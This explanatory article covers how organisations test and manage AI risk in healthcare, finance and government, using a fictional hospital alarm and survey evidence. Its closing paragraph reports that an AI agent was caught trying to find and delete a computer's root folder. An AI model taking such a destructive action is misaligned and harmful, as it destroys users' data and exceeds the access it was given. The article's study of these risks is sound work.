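# Why organisations struggle to assess and mitigate AI risk, and how test strategies for AI in critical sectors are built

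## AI risk and pre-deployment testing: the basic terms and an example

Hospitals, banks, power companies and public offices use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make decisions such as who needs a doctor first, who gets a loan, or which benefit claims to check again. Most of these systems learn from records of past cases rather than following rules written by hand. Pre-deployment testing means finding out, before anyone relies on such a system, how often it goes wrong, for whom, and with what consequences. Its terms come from software engineering, medicine, statistics and law, and the same term can mean different things in each field.

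In this example, the hospital, its patients and its figures are invented. The hospital wants to use a deterioration alarm, which is software that reads each ward patient's pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results, computes a score for the chance that the patient is about to get dangerously worse, and alerts a nurse when the score passes a threshold. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six real scores of this kind, three of them AI scores, across 362,926 patient encounters. One of the AI scores, eCART, did best, but NEWS, a simple score that staff can work out without a computer, beat the other two. A hospital that chose a score just because it used AI could easily have ended up with one that performed worse than NEWS.

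### Risk, and who answers for it

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, but gives no formula for combining them. Both matter, because a simple count of errors would treat minor and serious ones alike. For example, a patient-monitoring alarm may fail to warn that a patient is deteriorating, which is fairly rare and may be fatal, or it may call a nurse to a patient who is fine, which is common and usually takes a few minutes of the nurse's time.

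The probability that either error leads to harm depends on the ward as well as the software. A missed patient suffers only if no nurse notices in time. A false alarm does serious damage only if it pulls staff away from someone who needs them, or if there have been so many that staff stop responding.

Risk assessment means listing the possible harms, estimating how likely and how severe each one is, and judging which are too large to accept. Mitigation is any change that lowers the likelihood or severity of a harm. The hospital could lower the alarm's threshold, which would catch more patients but also produce more false alarms, so reducing one risk would increase another. Or it could keep the nurses' regular rounds, so that a patient the alarm misses goes unnoticed for four hours instead of twelve.

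The Act divides this work between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private purposes. In the simplest case, a company sells the alarm and the hospital uses it. A hospital whose own data team builds an alarm for its wards is both provider and deployer, because the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use.

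The provider also sets the intended purpose, which is the use described in the instructions, sales material and technical documents, including its context and conditions. Good results for an alarm meant for adults on general wards don't show how it would perform on a children's ward. The Act uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. One example would be a night nurse skipping a round because the alarm has been quiet.

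The distinction between an AI model and an AI system determines what a tester is testing. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found the definitions ambiguous and inconsistent, particularly on the boundary between model and system. They propose that, for neural networks, a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses those numbers). A system is the model plus further components, including an interface. A recital of the AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, makes much the same distinction.

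The distinction between a model and the application built on it can determine who is to blame. In the AlienChat case in China, which Sun and colleagues discuss, a court convicted the developers of a chat application of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because application-level components had elicited the behaviour.

A still broader definition of an AI system is useful for testing. It includes the laboratory feed that supplies the alarm, the pager that rings, and the nurse who may or may not respond.

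### Testing, evaluation and assurance

An AI system includes more than its model, so checking the model alone leaves most of the system unexamined. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), the framework of the UK's Cross-Government Testing Community, therefore distinguishes testing from evaluation. Testing means checking the whole system, including infrastructure, data flows, connections between programs and screens. Evaluation means judging how well the model performs against agreed quality attributes such as accuracy, fairness and robustness. Together, they should provide assurance, which is justified confidence that the system is safe, fair and accountable.

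In the hospital, testing means checking whether a blood result reaches the alarm under the right patient's name and whether the pager rings at three in the morning. Evaluation means counting how many of the patients who deteriorated the model flagged. Assurance is the confidence the medical director needs before signing off on the system. A model can do very well in evaluation while the system fails, for example because the alerts go to a desk that nobody staffs at night.

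Boban also distinguishes the terms in a second way: testing generates the evidence and evaluation interprets it in context. The framework's launch post, *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), repeats both distinctions, but they are not fully consistent. Running the model over old patient records is evaluation under the first distinction. Under the second, it is testing, and evaluation starts when someone asks whether the result is good enough for a particular ward. Usage is no more settled elsewhere. NIST, the US standards agency, used its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) to ask for public comments in August 2026 on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation. A hospital that reads "tested" in a supplier's brochure should ask what the supplier tested. In broad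 phrases such as "pre-deployment testing", the word "testing" covers both the system and the model.

The last two terms on NIST's list are verification, which confirms that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation, which confirms that it is fit for its intended use in real conditions. If the specification requires the alarm to score every patient once an hour, and it does, the alarm passes verification. But the study of early warning scores found that one of the AI scores, at its high-risk threshold, gave a median warning of one hour, compared with eight for NEWS and eleven for eCART. If the ward needs three hours to find an intensive care bed, an alarm with one hour's warning fails validation even though it meets its specification.

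### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

Conventional testing assumes that the code fully determines what the program does, so people can specify correct behaviour in advance and check for it. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) calls this a deterministic premise. Boban gives the example of a benefit for people with an income under £20,000 and savings under £5,000. A tester tries a claimant who meets both conditions, one who meets only one, one who meets neither, and one who earns exactly £20,000. If all four results are correct, there is little doubt that the program applies the rule correctly. If one is wrong, a programmer finds the faulty line and corrects it.

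Nobody can write such a rule for patients who are about to deteriorate, which is why the hospital needs a model that learns. Testers therefore lack a reliable way to tell what the right output is, which they call the test oracle problem. In *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus*, written for an international body that certifies software testers, Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues (2026) trace the problem partly to vague, incomplete or missing requirements.

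The hospital's records show which patients deteriorated, but they are only a partial check on the alarm. Suppose the alarm would have gone off for a patient just as a nurse happened to visit. The nurse noticed the problem and treated it, and the patient recovered. The record shows no deterioration, so a test against it would count a false alarm, even though the model was arguably right.

Alenezi's scheme replaces the missing rule with a statistical specification, which consists of a set of test data, some measures of quality, and a threshold for each measure. Wiesbrock (2026) explains in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that one misclassified picture does not show that an image recognition system is defective, and that there is no faulty line of code to correct. Testers have to judge the system by its error rate over many cases, and those cases must appear in the same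 proportions as in real use. Suppose a system recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A careful tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure 94% accuracy, while an equally careful tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. At the ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, about four to three, the accuracy is 90.7%.

Some AI systems are also harder to test because they give different outputs for the same input. *ALLMTS* (2026), a study of language models that sort patients by urgency, ran 50 scenarios ten times through each of four methods. The least consistent method, a model with web search, changed its answer between runs for 13 scenarios. A method that uses clinical guidelines was right on all ten runs for 47 scenarios.

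The risk is greater when the model takes actions. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) replayed clinical tasks five times with identical inputs. They compared the orders for tests, drugs and referrals placed by an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools). In one configuration, the agent placed orders in 43 tasks, and the orders differed between runs in all 43. In 28 of these tasks, the runs differed in a coded value, a dose or the substance to measure. The benchmark's pass-or-fail score did not capture much of this variation, since it was "fail" on every run in 22 of the 43 tasks.

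Those models were small enough for a hospital to run on its own machines, and they were configured to pick words partly at random. With the randomness off, the same set-up gave the same output every time. The rates therefore do not transfer to other models, but the example does support testing the configuration that staff will use and running it more than once.

The fictional alarm is what Dussa-Zieger and colleagues call a locked system. Its behaviour stays fixed after deployment, so the same readings give the same score, whereas an adaptive system keeps learning.

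Even so, the readings will change. This can cause distribution shift, which is a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, lists changes that can make a model's predictions fail, including a disease becoming more or less common, a new treatment guideline, and new laboratory hardware. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, which followed 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals, found significant shifts from sources including patient demographics, where patients arrived from, and laboratory assays. A model can therefore get worse even if nobody changes it, unlike a benefit rule, which gives the intended answers until someone edits it. Yet according to *Validation is not enough*, hospitals most often justify clinical AI by a single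 evaluation on past data.

Conventional software testing is still useful for AI systems. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), a technical specification from the two main international standards bodies, applies their existing software-testing standards to AI systems and uses each system's risks to choose the tests. Much of the alarm is ordinary software, and a conventional test can check whether the pager rings.

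### The alarm on 10,000 past admissions

Before switching the alarm on, the hospital tests it on the records of 10,000 past admissions by comparing its alerts with what happened to the patients. The records cover two groups of patients, A and B. One group fares worse than the other, and fairness testing examines this difference.

| | Patients | Deteriorated | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
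| Group A | 8,000 | 800 | 640 | 160 | 720 |
| Group B | 2,000 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 190 |
| All | 10,000 | 900 | 710 | 190 | 910 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real cases that the system catches. Here the alarm caught 710 of the 900 patients who deteriorated, or 79%. The false alarm rate is the share of people without the condition whom the system flags. The alarm flagged 910 of the 9,100 patients who did not deteriorate, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. The alarm flagged 1,620 patients in total (710 + 910), and 710 of them, or 44%, deteriorated.

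People easily confuse the last two. The false alarm rate is 10%, but 56% of the alarms are false. Both percentages are based on the same 910 patients, first as a share of everyone who stayed stable and then as a share of everyone who set off the alarm. The gap between them depends on the base rate, which is how common the condition is. Only 9% of patients deteriorated, so stable patients outnumbered those who deteriorated by about ten to one, and a 10% error rate among the stable patients produced more false alarms than true ones.

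The low base rate also makes the most familiar measure, accuracy, misleading. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. This alarm's accuracy is 89% (710 patients rightly flagged and 8,190 rightly left alone), but an alarm that never sounded would score 91%, because it would be right about all 9,100 stable patients.

The fictional alarm is very good by the standards of real ones. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* reports a sensitivity of 51.8% and a precision of 9.0% at the moderate-risk threshold of a newer version of eCART. At the high-risk threshold, precision rose to 14.2% and sensitivity fell to 38.6%. The comparison is loose because that study scored each patient many times during a stay, while the fictional hospital counts each admission once. But in both, a stricter threshold gives nurses fewer false alarms and misses more of the patients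 the alarm should catch.

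## Opacity: why organisations often cannot say how a system decides

A system is opaque to people who can see its inputs and outputs but cannot tell how one leads to the other. The hospital's medical director may see the alarm ring for one patient but not for another with similar readings, and be unable to say why. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), traced opacity to three sources: secrecy, lack of expertise, and the way learned models work. An organisation needs to know which of them it faces, because the remedy for one may not work for the others.

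### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

A provider may keep the workings of its system secret to stop competitors from copying the product or people from gaming it. It may withhold even basic facts. In bail and parole decisions, US courts use COMPAS, a commercial system that scores how likely a person is to be arrested again. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the score takes no account of how serious the current crime is, and that many judges may not know this. A judge who assumes that the score already accounts for the seriousness of the crime may give the crime too little weight, a mistake that one line of documentation could prevent.

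Secrecy also makes accusations hard to settle. The news organisation ProPublica could not read the COMPAS formula, so it built a model to approximate the scores. That model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that this doesn't follow. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an approximation can use race even if the original uses only age and criminal history. Anyone who could read the formula could check whether it uses race.

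The hospital can remedy secrecy by asking for disclosure before it signs a contract, while it still has bargaining power. It can ask for a list of the alarm's inputs, a description of the patients whose records were used to train it, and the exact definition of "deterioration" used in training. If the provider is worried about trade secrets, an outside auditor can read the details under a confidentiality agreement.

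The provider's documents do not help a hospital where nobody can interpret them. Suppose the provider sends a table of forty coefficients, the numbers by which the model multiplies each reading before adding up the results. A statistician might see within an afternoon that the alarm depends heavily on a blood test that surgical wards order routinely and other wards rarely order, but the manager who bought the system would see only numbers. The remedy is to hire, train or borrow people who can interpret the table. These skills are often scarce even in finance, which employs many analysts. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), firms ranked a lack of talent and skills second among the non-regulatory constraints on their use of AI, after the safety, security and robustness of the models.

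The remaining source of opacity is complexity. If the alarm is a neural network, training has adjusted thousands or millions of numbers to make its scores match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The engineers know how they designed and trained the network, but they may be unable to explain one patient's score because it depends on all those numbers together. If they retrain the network from a different random starting point, they can get a different set of numbers that performs about as well. Disclosure and expertise don't remove this kind of opacity. The hospital can choose a model simple enough to read, or test the system's behaviour from outside.

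The hospital can tell the three apart by asking who could answer its question. If the provider's engineers could answer but won't, the obstacle is secrecy. If the answer is in a file that nobody at the hospital understands, the obstacle is a lack of expertise. If the engineers don't know either, it is complexity. A single purchase can involve all three, for example when a provider builds its product on another company's model and has never seen that model's training data.

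### How well UK financial firms understand their AI

The best figures on how common the problem is come from British finance. In their 2024 survey, which 118 firms answered, the Bank of England and the FCA asked how well firms understood the AI technologies they used. Among firms that used AI or planned to within three years, 46% reported only partial understanding and 34% complete understanding. The regulators attributed the partial understanding largely to third-party models, which firms understood less well than their own.

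These are the firms' own ratings, and nobody checked whether a firm claiming complete understanding could explain a particular decision. In the same survey, 81% of the firms already using AI applied some method for explaining a model's outputs, most often by ranking how much each input contributes. Far fewer claimed to understand their AI completely, which gives some reason to doubt how much these methods achieve.

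The regulators published their next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. This time the results separate third-party systems from those built in-house. Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reports that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their internally developed AI systems, but only 24% claimed it of third-party systems. For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts.

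Secrecy and missing expertise probably explain much of that difference, since firms are likely to know what data went into their own systems and can ask the people who built them. If complexity were the main obstacle, firms should have reported trouble with their own systems too, because a neural network is no easier to read when the bank's own staff trained it. Complexity may still explain part of the difference, as the systems that firms buy may be more complex than those they build. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, made up 56% of all the systems reported, and few banks train such models themselves.

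Limited transparency was a major constraint on adopting third-party AI for 34% of respondents, and 54% had difficulty applying model risk management principles, which supervisors expect banks to follow, to vendors' models. Firms have also become more dependent on vendors for the AI systems they rate as highly material, meaning those with a large impact on the business or its customers. Third-party products made up 53% of these systems in 2026, up from 35% in 2024. Their share of all reported AI systems in 2026 was 39%.

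The two surveys used different questions, so the change from 34% to 24% in two years does not show that understanding fell. DIGIT notes that the regulators also warned that changes in respondents and scope limit direct comparisons.

### Can anyone manage the risk of a system they do not understand?

Figures like these invite a pessimistic conclusion, which rests on an argument with three premises:

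1. To manage a risk, an organisation must foresee when the harm will occur.
2. To foresee that, it must know how the system decides.
3. Nobody knows how learned models decide.

If all three premises are true, no organisation can manage the risks of learned models, and hospitals and banks should stop using them. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

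The demand for foresight is ambiguous. Managing a risk takes some foresight about how often harm will occur and to what kind of patient, but not a prediction for each case. An insurer can set its premiums by estimating how many houses will burn down next year, without knowing which ones. Similarly, the fictional hospital knows from its test that the alarm missed 190 of the 900 patients who deteriorated. Although it cannot tell which patient the alarm will miss next, it can keep the nurses' rounds going, which protects missed patients whoever they are.

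Distribution shift can make such an estimate outdated, and whether an organisation anticipates this depends partly on how much it knows about the system.

The philosopher Alex John London disputed the second premise in 2019 with examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism remains uncertain. In both cases, doctors could predict benefits and harms well enough to treat patients because they had observed what happened to people who took the drug.

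London adds that plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, the removal of the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue, because they believed that taking out more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually disproved this. Researchers stopped a trial of high-dose beta-carotene early because the people taking it, who were already at high risk of lung cancer, were developing the disease and dying more often than the control group. A doctor who insisted on a good explanation would have found one for the mastectomy but not for lithium. London concludes that medicine should judge an AI system by careful testing against the available alternatives. In London's view, choosing a less accurate model merely because people can follow its reasoning means accepting avoidable deaths.

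The examples refute the premise as it stands, because people can foresee harm without knowing the mechanism. But the comparison with drugs sets a high standard of evidence, which the hospital has not yet met. Drugs are tested in randomised trials, which compare patients who receive the drug with similar patients who do not. The hospital has only run its alarm on old records, which shows how well the alerts match what happened but not whether patients do better once nurses respond to them. The readings that feed the alarm may also change when the hospital buys new laboratory equipment, whereas a drug's chemistry does not. London's argument therefore does not justify skipping tests, and if anything a deployer who cannot tell how the model decides has to test more.

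Rudin's argument that a learned model need not be a black box, first posted a few months before London's essay appeared, bears on the third premise. Rudin argues that simple models often perform about as well as complicated ones on structured data, meaning tables of meaningful quantities such as age, blood pressure or income. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, but a model with three if-then rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest equally well. An algorithm learned those rules from data, and a judge can read all of them in under a minute.

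Simplicity also prevents mistakes unrelated to the model's accuracy on paper, such as typing errors. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred and their errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with about 2% of forms with two entries.

Rudin reports a similar result from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the data included free-text trouble tickets and accounting records of cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Seeing what the models were doing helped the team far more than the choice of algorithm, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. After the team corrected these, the most accurate models were simple ones.

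If Rudin is right, London's choice between accuracy and understanding often doesn't arise. How often it does is a factual question, and the answer differs for each use. The hospital's alarm works on pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results, the kind of data Rudin has in mind. The comparison of real early warning scores gives mixed evidence: an AI score came first, but NEWS beat the other two AI scores. The comparison also doesn't quite test Rudin's claim, because NEWS was designed by clinicians, not fitted to data by an algorithm. A fairer test would compare the AI score with a simple model learned from the same records. A hospital can ask the provider whether it has tried such a model and how much accuracy was lost.

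The claim is weaker for scans and free text. Rudin concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images, though some forms of it are possible without loss of accuracy. Nobody has a three-rule substitute for a language model that summarises patients' notes. The third premise is still largely true for such systems, and the deployer has to rely on London's answer.

### The pneumonia model

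In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. But another model, trained on the same records, consisted of readable rules, and one strange rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than others, but only because of the extra care they received. Hospitals knew that pneumonia was dangerous for them and often sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers suspected that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody would notice, so they decided not to use the network on patients.

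Ordinary testing would miss this problem, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Patients with asthma all receive intensive care, and 5% of them die, but 20% would die without it. A model trained on these patients' records will predict a 5% risk for patients with asthma. That prediction will match other records from the same hospitals, because those patients received intensive care too. But if a hospital uses the model to decide whom to send home, it will send home patients with asthma because they appear to be among the safest, and without intensive care their risk of death will be 20%.

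Good results on past data are therefore not enough to foresee this harm. A defender of London's view can reply that the testers checked only whether the model predicts deaths under existing care, although its intended use was to decide who receives that care. Validating it for that use would have meant studying what happens to patients when the model makes the decision. The reply is correct, but a doctor who reads the rule can find the error before anyone is harmed, whereas such a study could reveal it only after patients with asthma had gone home and become worse.

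Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Their model adds up separate contributions from each variable and from some pairs of variables, and a doctor can view each one as a graph. It was about as accurate as the more opaque methods they compared it with. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but this time a doctor could see the mistake and correct that term without changing the others.

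A hospital that cannot see inside the model can still find the asthma pattern by submitting the same patient's record twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the scores. This takes a minute, but somebody has to think of testing asthma. Outside testers find only the patterns they look for, whereas a readable model shows every variable, including those nobody was worried about.

The fictional alarm could have the same problem. Nurses watch some patients closely, notice trouble early and treat it, so the records show that few of these patients deteriorate. A model might learn from this that such patients are safe. If the ward then cuts back its rounds because the alarm is quiet, it removes the care that made the prediction true. The hospital could foresee this without understanding the model's arithmetic if it knew which outcome the model predicts, which patients it learned from,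 and what care they were receiving at the time. A provider can write these facts down, so when a hospital lacks them, the reason is usually secrecy or a failure to ask rather than complexity.

The second premise holds only in a narrower form. An organisation can foresee harm without knowing how a system decides, as long as the system is used in conditions similar to those of the test. When the system will change those conditions, by altering who receives care or gets a loan, the organisation also needs to know something about what its predictions depend on. How much it needs to know depends on who acts on the predictions. Blackman reviews the arguments for and against requiring explainability in medical AI, and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks explainability. The alarm calls a nurse, who can examine the patient,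 so a wrong score does not by itself decide anyone's treatment. Patients the alarm misses have less protection, because no alert prompts a nurse to examine them.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to reduce complexity by working out what the parts of a trained network do. Much of their work concerns neurons, small units that each combine many numbers into one. One difficulty is that a single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, so its activity may not show which one is present.

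When such work succeeds, an expert might discover a pattern like the asthma one without having to guess it first. But knowing what single neurons do is not enough to know how thousands of them combine to produce one decision.

The larger obstacle for most deployers is lack of access to the model's internals. To study neurons, a researcher needs the model's trained parameters and has to record what happens inside the network while it runs. A hospital that buys its alarm as an online service can do neither, because it only sends readings and receives a score. The same applies to a bank that rents a language model on those terms. An organisation that runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, has this access but would probably have to hire someone who can do the analysis. Other organisations depend on the provider to do the analysis and share the results, and have to negotiate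 for that before buying.

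## Awareness, motivation and ability: why risks go unmanaged inside organisations

Organisations also leave risks unmanaged when the system is easy to understand. Simple division is enough to show that, in the fictional hospital's test, the alarm caught 80% of the patients who deteriorated in group A but only 70% in group B. Yet the hospital may switch the alarm on without doing anything about the difference. The project team may have looked only at the totals and never calculated the rate for each group. Someone may have calculated the rates but not raised the difference, because doing so would have delayed a launch that was three weeks away. Or the team may have wanted to close the gap but been unable to, because the provider controls the model and the hospital has no statistician.

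Risks go unmanaged inside organisations because of failures of awareness, motivation and ability. Awareness means someone who could act on a risk knows it exists and roughly how serious it is. Motivation means this person has more reason to deal with the risk than to leave it. Ability means having the skills, methods, data and authority to deal with it. The scheme comes from research on why computer users do or don't follow security and privacy advice. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) applied it to people who build AI agents.

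A remedy for one barrier does nothing about the others, so a training course won't help a developer who knows about the risk but has no time to fix it. But the barriers can be hard to tell apart. For example, the hospital's project manager might never ask for results by group because a bad answer would delay the launch. The manager doesn't know about the gap, which looks like a lack of awareness, but the cause is a lack of motivation. Similarly, a team might say it has no time for a test that would take three months by hand. The barrier was ability if the team runs the test once better software cuts it to an afternoon, and motivation if it still doesn't.

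An organisation needs all three of awareness, motivation and ability to manage AI risk. A hospital that pays for a course on AI bias may see no change if its staff learn what to look for but have neither the data to check for it nor a manager who wants to know the result.

### What the largest companies acknowledge

The broadest evidence on awareness comes from documents that companies publish. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined 200 of the world's largest listed companies: the 100 with the highest market value and 100 picked at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They checked 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, against a list of 24 AI risks. A language model picked out passages that seemed to acknowledge a risk, and a human reviewer made the final decision for each company and each risk. A company qualified if it recognised that a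 risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

Even so, 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged none of the 24 risks. Among the top 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none (95% confidence interval: 54% to 70%). Companies in the top 100 acknowledged an average of about three risks. More than half of all acknowledgements concerned five risks: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud and scams, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity.

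Risks like those the hospital's alarm poses came up much less often. Of the top 100 companies, 41 acknowledged discrimination, where an AI system treats groups unequally. Only four acknowledged unequal performance, where a system is less accurate for some groups than for others, as the alarm is for groups A and B. Six acknowledged that people may rely too heavily on AI. Some of the 41 companies may have had unequal performance in mind, because it is hard to tell apart from discrimination. When two people independently labelled the same passages with specific risks, their labels overlapped by only about half to two-thirds.

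Whether a company ought to mention a risk depends on how serious the risk is and how exposed the company is to it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, had already used the Delphi method to ask 272 experts about the same 24 risks. In this method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can revise their answers. The experts rated how severe the harm from each risk was likely to be by 2030, how vulnerable each sector was, and who was responsible for managing it.

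Companies were no more likely to acknowledge the risks that experts considered most severe than other risks. The correlation between severity and acknowledgement was −0.16, with a confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.28, so it may well be zero. Three of the five most severe risks hardly appeared. None of the top 100 companies acknowledged the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI, or developers racing each other at the expense of safety. Four acknowledged that AI may acquire dangerous capabilities.

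This comparison is a poor test of whether companies know their own risks, because the experts rated harm to the world as a whole. A supermarket that uses AI to forecast its stock, for example, has little to say about a race between AI laboratories. The experts may also have been unusually worried, since they were specialists in AI risk and some had volunteered. Saeri and colleagues point out that AI risk specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

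Comparing companies against the vulnerability ratings for their own sector is fairer, and by that measure they did somewhat better. For each step up the five-point vulnerability scale, the chance that a company in the top 100 acknowledged a risk rose by 7.4 percentage points. But where experts judged a sector extremely vulnerable to a risk, its companies failed to acknowledge that risk 77% of the time. Experts placed finance among the most vulnerable sectors, but the banks and insurers in the top 100 acknowledged an average of 2.9 risks, the same as the average for the whole top 100.

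The main limit of this evidence is that disclosing a risk is different from managing it. A bank may test its credit model every month without publishing anything about it, or publish principles without doing any tests. The results give a small sign that disclosure and management are only loosely connected. Of the top 100 companies, 71 described some measure against AI risks but only 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three described a measure without acknowledging any risk. Companies rarely gave enough detail for Saeri and colleagues to match a measure to a risk. The researchers also emailed companies to ask for corrections, and 16 of the 173 that received the email replied.

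So a company's silence doesn't show which barrier it faces, if any. Its engineers may know things that its lawyers have advised it not to publish. Private answers are not very reassuring either. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AI and governance issues*, 78% of nearly 1,000 business leaders told the accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton in 2026 that they lacked strong confidence in passing an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. Grant Thornton sells advice to companies with this problem, and the 78% includes any leaders who were moderately confident.

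Becoming aware of risks also takes work. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) conclude from a literature review that most organisations do not systematically list how people could misuse their systems. Clever and well-meaning staff can miss an obvious risk because nobody gave them the job of looking for it.

### What gives developers a reason to act

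Researchers have to ask people to find out whether they see a risk and leave it anyway. Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 developers at IBM who had built AI agents for users and had worked on the risks. Each developer first marked which risks were relevant to their product. In an interview of about an hour, they ranked five of these risks and explained the order. They then took one risk that their team had tried to reduce and drew a "bow-tie" diagram of it. One side showed the causes and the controls meant to prevent them, and the other showed the consequences and the controls meant to soften them.

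The developers mostly ranked risks by their effect on the product. Fourteen gave high priority to risks that would make the agent worse at its task, 13 to those that would deter users, 12 to failures after launch, and 11 to breaches of regulation. More distant harms, such as job losses or loss of privacy for end users, were not among their main concerns. One developer had postponed dealing with the risk that the agent might exploit users' trust, because it was "much longer along the road map".

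Often this does no harm, because what hurts the product also hurts the people it serves. A developer whose agent answered questions about credit cards treated invented answers as intolerable because they could cost users heavily and break the rules. Harm is more likely to be overlooked when the injured person has no way to complain. If the hospital's alarm rings too often, the nurses will complain to the provider within a week. If it fails to ring for a patient who then deteriorates, the family may never learn that an alarm should have rung. The provider therefore hears a lot about false alarms and very little about missed patients, although missed patients are the more serious failure.

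The experts in the Delphi study saw the same mismatch on a larger scale. They judged users and the public the most vulnerable to AI risks, but assigned most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues observe that this is normal in aviation and medicine, where the public bears the danger and engineers and regulators have to prevent it. Mandatory standards and liability give the responsible people there a reason to act. For AI, such mechanisms are new or missing. Where they exist, they seem to influence developers, since the IBM interviewees named the EU's data protection law and AI Act as reasons to give a risk higher priority.

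The developers also described drawbacks to mitigation, most often the engineering effort. Of the 35 developers, 22 described mitigation as extra work on systems that were already complicated. The work continues after launch, because people keep finding new ways to attack an agent and somebody has to update the defences. Twelve said that controls made the agent perform worse, ten that mitigation competed with other business priorities, and nine that they were short of time.

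Fifteen developers described limited ownership, meaning that a risk arose in a part another team had built, or that they did not see it as their job. One of them, the developer of the credit card agent, would make the agent's behaviour as reproducible as possible and considered whatever remained "basically the organization's responsibility", although no one was there to accept that responsibility on the organisation's behalf.

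Lee and colleagues count limited ownership as a barrier to motivation, but it can equally be a barrier to ability. Another developer's agent depended on a tool with a security flaw, and the team that owned the tool did not consider the flaw a priority. The developer's team wanted to fix it but had no control over the tool's code, so they had to look for a workaround.

### When the cure removes the usefulness

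Developers who try to manage risks may still lack the means to do so. Thirteen of the 35 interviewees said that mature controls for AI agents did not exist yet, and ten said that they lacked ways to assess the risks. One of the ten worked on an agent for legal and compliance questions, where it was almost impossible to say which answers were correct, another instance of the test oracle problem. Another needed test cases from the client's field but could not get enough of them from the client.

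Organisations can be unable to manage a risk for different reasons. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems on which scientists have not yet agreed from problems where the answer is known but organisations fail to apply it. A hospital without a statistician has the second kind of problem and can solve it by hiring one. A developer who needs a dependable way to keep an AI agent within its instructions may have the first kind, which more money will not solve this year.

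Many of the available controls also made agents less useful. An agent is valuable because it can decide which steps to take, which tools to use and how to handle something unexpected, but most of its particular risks come from the same freedom. Developers therefore reduced the risks by limiting that freedom. Fifteen of the 35 fixed some of the agent's steps or answers in advance, eight restricted its tools, seven made it ask a person for approval, and five gave it easier problems. One developer said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is".

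One developer replaced a product's fixed-keyword search with an agent that wrote its own database queries, because the agent could adapt to more kinds of request. However, the product no longer behaved the same way each time. By the time of the interview, it ran as a "predefined workflow", which is much closer to the original keyword search.

Some of the safety controls that developers described do little to reduce an agent's usefulness to customers. Developers gave agents the same access to data as the user they were working for, checked results before passing them on, and designed actions so that someone could undo them. Controls can also block actions that no customer would want. IBM's cybersecurity team, for example, caught one agent trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a computer.

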